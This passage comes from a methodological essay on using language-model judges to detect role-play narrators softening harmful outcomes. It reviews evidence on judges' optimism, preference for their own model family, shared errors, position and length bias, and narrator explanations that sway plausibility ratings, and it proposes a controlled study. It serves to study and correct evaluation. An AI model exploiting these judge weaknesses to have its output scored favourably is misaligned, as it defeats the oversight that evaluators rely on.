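The benchmark also gives some reason for optimism about judges. The judge model gave its heaviest penalties for failures to portray negative traits, such as cruelty and manipulativeness. A model can apparently detect when other models fail to write a convincing villain, at least when the prompt lists the traits to look for. But a judge of narrated outcomes has no such list to indicate how badly a scene should end.

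### Playing a person and predicting one

The most useful evidence on how narrating differs from judging comes from surveys. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues compared 18 models' answers with those of real respondents on 406 questions from three large social surveys and a cross-cultural study of choices under risk. Their win rate is 0.5 when a model is no more benevolent than people and higher when it leans towards the kinder or more socially approved answer.

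The average win rate was 0.53. It was highest for avoiding harm and for giving socially desirable answers, at 0.57 each. The "emotional softening" category, which concerns survey answers rather than story outcomes, showed no clear preference.

Three of the models also answered under three instructions. They answered as themselves, played a person with a given background, or predicted which option that person would choose. In all three models, the bias was largest when they answered as themselves, smaller in role-play and smallest in prediction.

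This is mildly encouraging, because a role-play model acts out a story while a judge model predicts what would follow. If the same order holds for stories, the judge's bias will be smaller than the narrator's, and the test will detect softening but underestimate it. For example, if the narrator's bias were 0.51 and the judge's were 0.20, the test would measure a gap of 0.31.

The models were less biased when predicting people's answers, but they still predicted kinder answers than people had given. This is probably the best evidence that judge models would be optimistic, because it compares predictions with real answers.

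Li and colleagues also rewrote the personas to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. The models' answers still did not fall below the human average on harm avoidance, helpfulness towards others or social desirability. A role-play model might have a similar limit when it narrates what a cruel guard does to a prisoner.

Using a newer model may not remove the bias. The bias grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, although across all the models, the more capable ones had slightly less of it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the bias in the three families tested. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased it in four of five Qwen2.5 models.

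*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) points to a similar difference between acting and predicting. Its dilemmas about whether to report someone vary in the severity of the matter and the closeness of the relationship. The models' own decisions were closer to what they considered morally right than to what they predicted people would do. A model that behaves well in a story may therefore still predict people's behavior more realistically.

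These findings apply best to outcomes that depend on someone's choice, such as whether a mugger fires his gun. They are weaker evidence about the roof jump, where the harm depends on the height of the fall and the concrete below.

### Generous scores

Judge models often score stories higher than people do and also favour AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people and Llama-3.3-70B scored stories on 11 qualities, each on a 5-point scale. On average, the model scored human-written stories 1.34 points higher than people did, and AI stories 1.59 points higher. Most of the excess therefore applied to all stories, and AI stories gained about a quarter of a point more. The model's preference for AI stories may be larger than this, because every AI story received a perfect score on six of the qualities and could not score higher.

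The Llama judge seems to have preferred AI writing in general. The paper calls this self-preference, but the stories came from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Anthropic and Google models, not Llama models. The judge that scored AI stories above fiction from *The New Yorker* may have had the same general preference.

Judge models are sometimes too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), they were given 300 plots, half of them creative, and asked to pick out the creative ones. They picked only three, and tended to rate the plots as unoriginal. Their strictness may depend on how demanding the rubric sounds.

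None of these scores measured how likely an outcome was. A judge model could give every story full marks for creativity and still accurately estimate how often people survive a ten-metre fall.

### Preference for related models

A judge model may score text from its own model family highly because the text is good. To separate quality from preference, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of 5,364 responses by nine models and had the same nine models judge them. It used a regression to adjust for each response's human rating and each judge's general leniency, then estimated how much higher a judge still scored responses from itself or its family.

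GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored both too high. Two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own responses, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show that a preference for better responses can easily be mistaken for bias. Four families of open models made 9,312 judgments of one another's responses, compared in pairs. The obvious measure of bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. On that measure, Qwen, the strongest family, favoured itself by 16 percentage points, while Yi, the weakest, showed no preference.

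A better comparison is between different judges rating the same responses. With ties counted as half a win, Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the time when Qwen was the judge and 54.4% when the other three models were, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's responses won 49.7% of the time when Yi was the judge and 42.1% when the others were, also a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the win rate was 3.4 to 8.4 points higher when the judge came from the same family as the responses.

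Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to the judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. If judges score predictable text higher, and happy endings are predictable to them, family preference and optimism could reinforce each other: a happy ending from a related model could score higher both because the model is related and because the ending is happy. But Awuni and colleagues did not test the causal link, and their measure of predictability reflects wording as well as events.

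Using a judge from a different company is a sensible precaution against family preference, though not against a shared optimism.

### Similar models, similar mistakes

Models built by different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. They calculated how similar each judge was to the model it was marking, using a measure much like kappa in which expected agreement depends on the two models' accuracy. Two models count as similar on this measure if they make the same mistakes.

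Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, even after adjusting for the marked model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

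A judge model can mark a wrong answer as right because it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same mistakes. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement on wrong answers was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong options mislead both people and models more than others do.

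Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well people's CVs suited a job. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating appears in both models' errors.

In the roof scene, a judge model that would have written the broken ankle itself may tend to accept it. Several judges from different companies could then agree and all be wrong, much as the judges in STRIVE tended to miss the same sentences. But wrong answers to exam questions are neither too mild nor too harsh, so shared mistakes on them show only that judge and role-play models could share an optimistic bias.

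Models may also share a standard that people do not. Contreras had 25 chatbots describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire, and compared the answers with ratings of their responses by judge models and by people. For responsiveness, which covers how well a chatbot engages with users and adapts to them, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. No judge rated a chatbot from its own company, and differences in length and formatting did not explain the result.

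The evidence is thin. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and Contreras describes the pattern as suggestive. With five traits, a difference this strong would appear by chance in at least one of them about one time in five. The study also does not cover good or bad outcomes. If the pattern is real, though, a judge and a role-play model could agree because of what they have in common, not because their answers match what readers think.

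### Do judge models expect good outcomes?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure optimism directly. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios, such as someone taking an exam. In separate prompts, the models estimated the probability of a good outcome and of the matching bad one. The two answers should add up to 100. The benchmark's main measure is:

skew = P(good) − [100 − P(bad)]

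Cho and Koshiyama interpret positive skew as optimism and negative skew as pessimism. Skew was positive for 14 models, ranging from 4.2 to 16.6, and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

Skew measures whether a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions, not whether it favours good outcomes. The formula simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two answers leaves it unchanged. A model that answers 70 for passing the exam and 40 for failing has a skew of 10, and so does a model that answers 40 for passing and 70 for failing. A model that answers 95 for passing and 5 for failing is extremely optimistic, but its skew is zero.

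On average, GPT-5.4-mini gave good outcomes a probability of 57.3% and bad outcomes 55.8%, while Sonnet 4.6 gave them 43.4% and 48.9%. Averaging P(good) with 100 − P(bad) gives a single estimate of success for each model, which is 50.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47.3% for Sonnet 4.6. These estimates differ by only 3.5 points, although the sums of P(good) and P(bad) differ by about 21. The scenarios have no known outcomes, so either model could be more accurate.

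The benchmark is still useful for designing a test for softening. If a judge model rates each possible ending in a separate prompt and overrates all of them, the weights will be too even. In the benchmark, the inconsistency disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. For realistic scenes, researchers could therefore put actual injury rates in the judge's prompt, or use those rates as the weights without using a judge.

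### Evidence against a shared bias

Models often judge bad behaviour more harshly than people do, which suggests they aren't positive about everything. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes, and compared the results with a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models were harsher than people on cruelty, unfairness and restrictions of liberty, but more lenient on disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity. Grizzard's team also found that models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did.

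A model can give harsh moral ratings and still be optimistic about outcomes. For example, it can rate a death as terrible and also underestimate how likely it is. Training a model to avoid harm might even encourage both tendencies.

A harsh judge model can also hide softening by itself when the expected severity comes from human ratings. If the judge scored the broken ankle as 4 instead of 3, the gap for that ending would fall from 0.96 to −0.04.

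Differences between models are better evidence against a single shared bias. *Narrative Landscape* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had six models plan stories by choosing 20 elements from a list of 200. Each model did this 160 times under each of three instructions. With the basic instruction, GPT-5 used only 123 elements across all its plans, while Qwen used all 200. Choices usually differed more between models than between instructions given to the same model.

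Training also affects models differently. Cho and Koshiyama compared chat models with their versions from before chat training, and found that skew had fallen in all five Qwen models and risen in all four Llama models. Two companies' models can therefore estimate probabilities quite differently.

Models that differ from one another can still share a bias. The four models in Nonaka and Perry's study varied widely in how positive they made their characters' relationships, but all four made them more positive than the human writers did. Judge models could likewise differ in how optimistic they are and still all be biased towards good outcomes.

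### A study that could separate the explanations

The missing evidence is a comparison between judge models' expectations and outcomes whose likelihood and severity are already known. A study could provide it as follows:

1. Choose 40 realistic situations with good injury records, such as falls from known heights. The records show how often each level of injury really occurs.
2. Have human writers produce four endings for each situation, from unhurt to death. Have a model from each of four families write endings at the same four levels, and have a panel of people confirm the severity of every ending.
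3. Have one judge model from each family rate every ending separately, without knowing who wrote it. The judge scores how severe the ending is and estimates the probability of an outcome that bad in that situation.
4. Compare the severity scores with the panel's scores, and the probabilities with the injury records.

This would take 3,200 ratings of each kind, about a third of the number of judgments Awuni and colleagues collected. Fixing the severity levels is essential because the models might write mostly mild endings if they chose their own. A preference for AI text would then look like a preference for mild outcomes.

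Each bias would leave a different pattern of errors in the probability estimates:

| Judge's bias | Mild ending by a person | Severe ending by a person | Mild ending by the judge's family | Severe ending by the judge's family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | too high | too high | too high | too high |
| Family preference | correct | correct | too high | too high |
| Optimism | too high | too low | too high | too low |

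The human-written endings are the most important part of the design, because family preference cannot affect them. If a judge overrates the mild ones and underrates the severe ones, it is optimistic. Endings from unrelated models would show whether a judge favours AI writing in general. A judge might have several of these biases at once. A regression like the one by Spiliopoulou and colleagues could estimate the size of each if it included a term for severity.

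To find out whether the bias is shared, the researchers would also have each model narrate the same situations freely. This would give each model one figure for its bias as a narrator and another for its bias as a judge. If some judges were close to neutral, researchers could use those. If all the judges were about as optimistic as the narrators, switching to another company's model would not help, and the expected severity would have to come from injury records or people.

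For fantasy worlds, a human panel would have to estimate the probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama point out that people also have an optimism bias, so the panel's estimates for dragon attacks could be too hopeful. Its estimates for the realistic falls would give some idea of how large that bias is.

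## Do order, length and added explanation change the ratings?

The order of two texts affects many judge models, though it hardly affects the newest ones. Length also affects ratings, but recent judge models may rate longer texts lower rather than higher. Adding an argument to an outcome can move its plausibility rating by about one point on a five-point scale, which is a problem when the narrator supplies the argument.

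### Which text comes first

To test for order effects, researchers usually have a judge model compare the same two texts twice, swapping their order the second time. The position flip rate is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts favour different texts. It is 0% for a judge model whose verdicts don't depend on order or chance, 100% for one that always picks the first text, and about 50% for one that picks at random.

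*RP-Bench*, the community leaderboard for role-play, reports that the judge changed its verdict in 64% of 168 comparisons when the two responses swapped positions. The 95% interval is about 57% to 71%. If the judge had to name a winner each time, guessing would have produced a flip rate of about 50%, so the judge must have favoured one of the two positions.

Other studies found much lower rates. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judge models on 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of them, and four releases of the stronger MiniMax M2 changed theirs on 12% to 15%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, but the latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7%.

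Some flips have nothing to do with order, because a judge model may also change its mind when it sees the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract one from the other:

excess = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change after a plain repetition

On 439 questions, ranging from code to role-play, the excess was at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it was 37 and 21 in 100. This is the best evidence that order effects have nearly disappeared from current judge models. The finding doesn't extend to typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 in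 100. Typed decision models are still tempting for anyone with thousands of scenes to rate, because a typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much.

The layout of the prompt can determine which position a judge favours. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judge models choose between AI summaries of the same news article. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the judge's choice in 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for only 1%. With the article last, it favoured the second summary. A judge might likewise favour the first ending when a prompt describes the roof scene and then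 gives two endings.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which text is better. Their evidence is mixed, since the pairs on which judges flipped were barely more alike in wording than the others. But if they are right, a judge should flip less often when comparing a death with a bruise than when comparing two fractures. Detecting subtle softening depends on comparisons of the second kind, between outcomes of similar severity.

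Order effects can create a false difference between role-play models or hide a real one. Suppose two models narrate equally severe endings, and a researcher always shows the same model's ending first. A judge that tends to pick the first ending as more severe would rate that model as harsher. Randomizing the order prevents that error but leaves noise. If one model's ending is more severe in 80% of pairs, and position alone decides 40% of the verdicts, the judge will pick that model's ending only 68% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5).

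### A judge can repeat itself and still be biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* why rerunning a judge model on the same prompts, as researchers often do, isn't a sufficient check. They tested 21 judge models on pairs of texts, showing each pair in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts won by the text shown first.

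| Judge model | Agreement with itself on repeated runs | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 |

Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated, yet it chose the text in one position about 69% of the time. Consistent verdicts don't rule out position bias, since a judge that always chose the first text would be even more consistent.

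A judge with little position bias on one task can be more biased on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002 in the study by Norman and colleagues, but in *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogues, it favoured the response in the top position by 4.7 percentage points. People showed little preference for either position. Norman and colleagues also found that the median flip rate rose from 0.09 on ordinary chat answers to 0.17 on a harder benchmark, although the rate fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

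Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote improves accuracy only slightly. When Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The Qwen3 judges made nearly the same errors each time, with correlations of 0.94 or more between the errors in different votes. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

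### Longer texts

The simplest measure of length bias is how often the longer text wins. In the summaries that Zarei and colleagues collected, it won 74% of the pairs with a clear verdict. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.25.

Neither measure separates length from quality, since a longer summary may also contain more of the facts. Zarei and colleagues therefore had the models revise each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The length gap between winning and losing summaries shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. One extra word is unlikely to affect a judge's choice, so the remaining preference for longer summaries probably reflects content that tends to come with length.

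Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect in chat answers. The correlation with length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they used only one rubric and warn against assuming the problem is solved.

A padding test is more direct because it adds words without adding content. Yang and colleagues attached a fixed, harmless string of text to answers, and their measure of length bias ranged from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one was wordier. After the rewrite, 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 31% for o4-mini and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

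Both results suggest that better judges are less biased toward padded answers. But a test that pads only the worse answer can't detect a bias against padding, because a judge with that bias will look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer, and all five of their 2026 judges then switched away from it more often than chance would explain, despite instructions to ignore length. A judge that rewards useful detail and penalizes filler could show almost no overall correlation with length, which may explain the small correlations in Norman and colleagues' study.

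Role-play models write replies of very different lengths. In *RP-Bench*, Grok 4.1's averaged 137 words and Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 534. These studies measured which answer a judge preferred, and none tested whether a longer narration gets a higher severity score. A judge might rate a broken ankle as more severe after reading three paragraphs about it, or as less severe if much of that text describes the street.

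A researcher could easily test whether padding changes severity ratings by adding a hundred words about the weather to an ending and comparing the scores. Human raters should take the same test, since people also have a length bias. In *MTalk-Bench*, human raters favoured longer responses by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 17.3 for the judge models.

### A single message or the whole dialogue

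Ratings can depend more on how much of a story the raters read than on how long each reply is. *RP-Bench* collected 2,013 votes from 338 people who compared single messages. In a second test, 116 people cast 434 votes on complete 12-turn dialogues. The two tests produced essentially unrelated rankings of role-play models, with a correlation of −0.13. Scores from a judge model that read whole sessions correlated at 0.495 with the votes on complete dialogues, but slightly negatively with the votes on single messages.

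The human sample is small and self-selected. The voters were volunteers from a role-play community, and the benchmark's designers calibrated it on about 12 chats by about five users. The rankings are also imprecise, since the 95% intervals of the top-ranked and bottom-ranked models overlap among the complete dialogues. *RP-Bench* says its ranking inverts between the two tests, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

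The contrast still matters for softening, because a role-play model can undo harm it has already narrated. It might break the character's ankle in one message and have her sprint across a car park two messages later. A judge that scored only the first message would record a fair outcome, so the judge needs to read far enough ahead to see whether the injury lasts.

### Arguments for and against an outcome

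*Arguments that Alter Minds* tested whether an argument changes how plausible an answer seems. The experiment used 100 everyday questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. The researchers collected 3,000 human ratings of answers shown with the argument for, the argument against, or both, and compared them with 1,000 earlier ratings of the same answers shown with neither. Seventeen language models also rated the answers under all four conditions, giving 13,600 more ratings.

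The table shows how the average rating changed, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), for the half of the questions that were about social situations. The general-knowledge questions gave similar results.

| Answer | Argument shown | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | For | −0.26 | +0.26 | +0.42 |
| Correct | Against | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.09 |
| Correct | Both | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
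| Wrong | For | +0.47 | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Wrong | Against | −0.49 | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | Both | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.22 |

Adding a supporting argument to wrong answers raised the models' ratings nearly twice as much as people's. For correct answers, which were mostly obvious, it raised the models' ratings but lowered people's. The paper's explanation for the drop is that people don't expect anyone to argue for what everyone already knows, so an argument for an obvious claim makes them start to doubt it.

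The arguments described circumstances that would matter if true, but contained no new evidence. An argument's length had almost no relation to the size of the shift, which suggests that a short argument can have as large an effect as a long one.

A role-play model could have the same effect on a judge by explaining why a fall did no harm. It might write that the character walked away unhurt because she rolled as she landed, the way her uncle had taught her, and that the drop had looked worse than it was. The detail about the roll is a reason to believe the mild ending, and the remark about the drop is a reason to doubt the severe ones.

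Earlier, plausibility ratings of 2 for the unhurt landing and 4 for each of the other endings gave an expected severity of 3.57. If the narrator's explanation raised the unhurt landing's rating to 3, expected severity would fall to 3.40. If it also lowered the other ratings to 3, expected severity would fall to 3.25. The total drop of 0.32 is more than half of the softened role-play model's gap of 0.51.

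These shifts are only a rough guide to how ratings of stories would change. The experiment used short answers to everyday questions and presented its arguments separately from those answers, whereas a narrator's explanation is part of the text the judge rates. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before.

### When added detail makes an outcome feel likelier

A narrator can make a convenient circumstance true just by writing it. Suppose the ending reveals that a van full of mattresses was parked below the roof. This makes a safe landing easy to believe, but the ending as a whole is now less probable because it requires both the van and the safe landing.

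If there is a 1% chance of such a van being there, and a 90% chance of landing on it unhurt if it is, the probability of the whole ending is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. That is less than half the 0.02 probability of landing unhurt in any way. A judge that treats the van as certain would answer 0.90, which is 100 times too high.

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983, and *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reprints the best-known example. Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second answer because it fits the description, but it can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is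 also a bank teller.

In direct tests, recent models usually follow the rule that a combination of events is never more probable than any one of those events alone. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 50 items. The models broke the rule in 0% to 10% of cases.

They did worse when evidence accumulated. As evidence for one conclusion is added to a scenario, the estimated probability should keep moving toward that conclusion, but it moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. This is a concern for stories in which the narrator gives one excuse after another.

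A model may also pass because it recognizes the problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave the typed decision model Jev two versions of a task like the Linda problem, 500 times each. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on an edited version, whichever answer came first. The result covers only one task and one model, and Jev is not a language model that reasons in writing, but it shows that a perfect score on a famous puzzle can be weak evidence that a model will solve other versions of it.

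None of these tests used story endings. A researcher could adapt them by writing each ending with and without a convenient detail and asking for the two probabilities in separate prompts. A judge that gives the detailed ending a higher probability has made the mistake.

### Controls

The basic control for pairwise ratings is to run every comparison in both orders. An ending counts as worse only if the judge picks it both times, and a split decision counts as a tie. At *RP-Bench*'s flip rate, this would leave only about 60 of the 168 comparisons with a winner. Repeating the comparisons in the same order shows how many flips are noise. Pointwise ratings avoid order effects unless the judge scores several endings in one prompt, in which case the researcher should shuffle them.

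Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it write an analysis of both summaries before choosing. When judges rated each quality separately, the two changes together reduced disagreements between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. Offering "equal" without the analysis sometimes increased disagreements. Much of the improvement came from judges declaring ties, and the same summary won in both orders for only 9% to 29% of pairs. The verdicts became more stable, but the study had no human ratings to test whether they became more accurate.

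Matching lengths takes more care with stories than with summaries. A role-play model asked to shorten an ending may cut the injury. It is safer to generate many tellings of each scene and compare those of similar length. Some benchmarks use pairs matched this way. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 pairs of creative texts of similar length, some of them role-play, with verdicts from professional evaluators.

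To control for the narrator's explanations, researchers can have the judge rate each outcome twice, first as written and then with the explanations removed. In the roof scene, the judge would then read only that she jumped ten metres onto concrete and walked away. If the plausibility rating falls sharply, the first rating depended on the narrator's explanation.

The editor must keep every fact that the story established before the character acted. For example, the editor keeps mattresses mentioned in an earlier chapter but removes any that first appear in the ending. The editor must also leave the harm unchanged, or the two severity scores won't be comparable. No published study appears to have tried this on narrated outcomes, so a researcher should first check on a small sample that people agree on which sentences are justifications.

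## How much does the wording of the rubric matter?

More detailed rubrics have improved judge models' agreement with people only slightly on average, though the gain has been larger for stories. Seemingly cosmetic choices can matter more. For example, changing the order of the questions in a prompt can move scores by nearly as much as the softening in the roof-jump example.

### What a rubric has to settle

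As the superhero's jump showed, raters first need to know which world's rules apply.

Raters also need to know what period to consider. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) gave crowdworkers a sentence and asked how plausible it was that a second statement would be true during or shortly after the first. They explain that without this limit, most statements are technically plausible in some imaginary world. The period also affects how severe an outcome seems. A broken ankle is disabling on the day of the jump but may be forgotten a year later, while a head injury can look trivial at first and kill the jumper overnight.

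The rubric also has to specify whose harm counts, for example when a companion dies. The other choices are how many levels to use, what to call them, and whether to ask for plausibility and severity in one prompt.

### Bare, labelled and anchored scales

A bare scale defines only its endpoints, 1 (not severe) and 5 (very severe). This leaves it up to the judge model whether a 5 means death or just the worst thing likely to happen in a gentle story.

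A labelled scale names every level, as in the five labels Zhang and colleagues used: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. In their examples, it is very likely that a newly bought clock runs, likely that a garage with an axe in it also has a car, and technically possible that someone shoots the pieces in a heated game of checkers. Their workers agreed moderately, with an average kappa of 0.54, even though they had passed a screening test. The labels put the levels in order but don't define the boundaries between them.

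Zhang and colleagues also had workers rate how likely the second and third sentences of short stories were, given the first. The workers rated many of these sentences plausible rather than likely or very likely. A story in which every sentence was very likely would be dull, so a single outcome rated "plausible" doesn't count against a narrator.

An anchored scale adds a worked example at some or all levels, as the life-event raters' slides did. Examples show where the boundaries between levels are, but a judge model might match an ending to the example with the most similar words instead of the one with the most similar harm.

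### Two scales for the roof jump

For the plausibility scale below, the judge assumes a world like ours and estimates how many of 100 people who made this jump would have this kind of outcome within a month. The numbers in brackets are illustrative, like the earlier weights.

| Level | Label | Out of 100 jumps | Roof-jump outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | None | She floats to the ground |
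| 2 | Technically possible | Fewer than 5 | She is unhurt (2) |
| 3 | Plausible | 5 to 24 | She dies in hospital some days later (10) |
| 4 | Likely | 25 to 74 | She breaks an ankle (28), has a long hospital stay (40), or dies at any point (30) |
| 5 | Very likely | 75 or more | She is hurt in some way (98) |

The severity scale covers the character alone and her worst condition during the same month.

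| Level | Label | Condition | Roof-jump outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unharmed | No injury | She walks away |
| 2 | Minor | Injuries that heal without treatment | Grazed hands and bruised heels |
| 3 | Serious | An injury that needs treatment but no long hospital stay | A broken ankle |
| 4 | Grave | A long hospital stay or a lasting disability | A shattered pelvis |
| 5 | Fatal | Death | She dies |

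Tying each plausibility label to a range of frequencies makes the ratings usable as weights. Earlier, using the level numbers as weights lowered the expected severity from 3.96 to 3.57. Using the middle of each range instead, 2.5 for the unhurt landing and about 50 for each of the others, gives 3.95. The result is this close partly because the three harmful endings happen to be about equally common in this example, but the method would also help when they aren't.

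Two careful raters could still disagree about how plausible an outcome is. Suppose a character breaks her left ankle and has no other injury. One rater might estimate how often people break an ankle and answer "likely", while another might estimate how often they break the left one and nothing else, and answer "plausible". Asking about "an outcome about this severe" would have both raters estimate the same thing.

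If a character breaks her ankle and is left with a limp, the injury fits level 3 of the severity scale based on its treatment but level 4 based on its effects, and nobody can know after a month whether the limp will last. If the scene ends as the ambulance doors close on her, the judge again has to decide whether to count what will probably follow. The word "likely" could also be misread, because in everyday English it usually means more than half the time. It may be safer to use the numbers without the labels.

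### Does more detail help?

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts with different amounts of instruction. The simplest prompt asked for a rating of a response's quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). A second named the criterion to rate, and a third also defined the criterion and usually described each level of the scale. One of the full rubrics was close to a plausibility scale and asked how far a story obeys common sense, from "full of absurd things" to complete agreement with it.

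The table shows correlations with human ratings. The two story rows are averages across models.

| Ratings compared | Bare scale | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models, all texts | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, all texts | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Stories from HANNA | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Stories from TheNextChapter | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved when the prompt named the quality to be rated, but the full rubric brought no further improvement. The paper concludes that detailed instructions help only a little. On both collections of stories, however, the full rubric raised the correlation by 0.06 or 0.07 beyond what naming the quality achieved, perhaps because people's standards for fiction are harder to guess than their standards for summaries.

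These models are long outdated, and correlations would miss a rubric that moved every severity score down by a point.

### Literal readings and unused top levels

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All five judges used the same criteria to rate texts from nine collections with human ratings. Seven of the collections mainly used ordered levels, and on six of those seven, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than people did.

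The largest shortfall was on essays by teenagers learning English. People put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the language models put at most 4% there. Raising every score by one level would have increased Gemini's exact agreement with people from 30% to 60%, and Luna's from 14% to 47%.

The wording of the levels seems to matter. The grammar levels differed only in how many errors they allowed ("many", "some", "minimal"), and Jev and the language models matched the human level at most 19% of the time. The cohesion levels mentioned things a reader can point to, such as transitional words, and the judges matched the human level 36% to 45% of the time, about as often as one human rater matched another (45%). Grammar and cohesion differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive evidence that a severity scale that mentions hospital stays would work better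 than one that runs from "somewhat severe" to "extremely severe".

The judges may also have read the criteria more literally than people did. Raters marked 50 of 120 answers "entirely accurate", the top level for factual accuracy, while Jev marked 12 of 118 that way. Two of three raters gave the top level to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. Jev and the language models all called that answer partially accurate, which seems to fit the rubric better.

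People may instead have followed conventions that the rubric left out. The same definition of "engaging" applied to two collections of chat replies. In one, raters used the top level 59% of the time, and the judges scored about 0.7 to 1.0 levels below them. In the other, raters used it 35% of the time, and the judges scored at most 0.3 levels below them. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters graded each reply against the others in its collection. Readers of a horror campaign might likewise call a broken ankle minor because the other characters have suffered much worse.

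Literal reading, unstated conventions, similar training and a reluctance to give top levels could all contribute, and the study can't separate their effects. The Decider is also an exception, because it nearly matched the human raters' agreement on the essays and gave the rating "entirely accurate" more often than people did.

Adding more judges is unlikely to fix a badly worded level. For Jev's most confident errors on the ordered scales, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, whereas about 50% would have done so if the errors had been independent.

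### If a judge avoids the top of the severity scale

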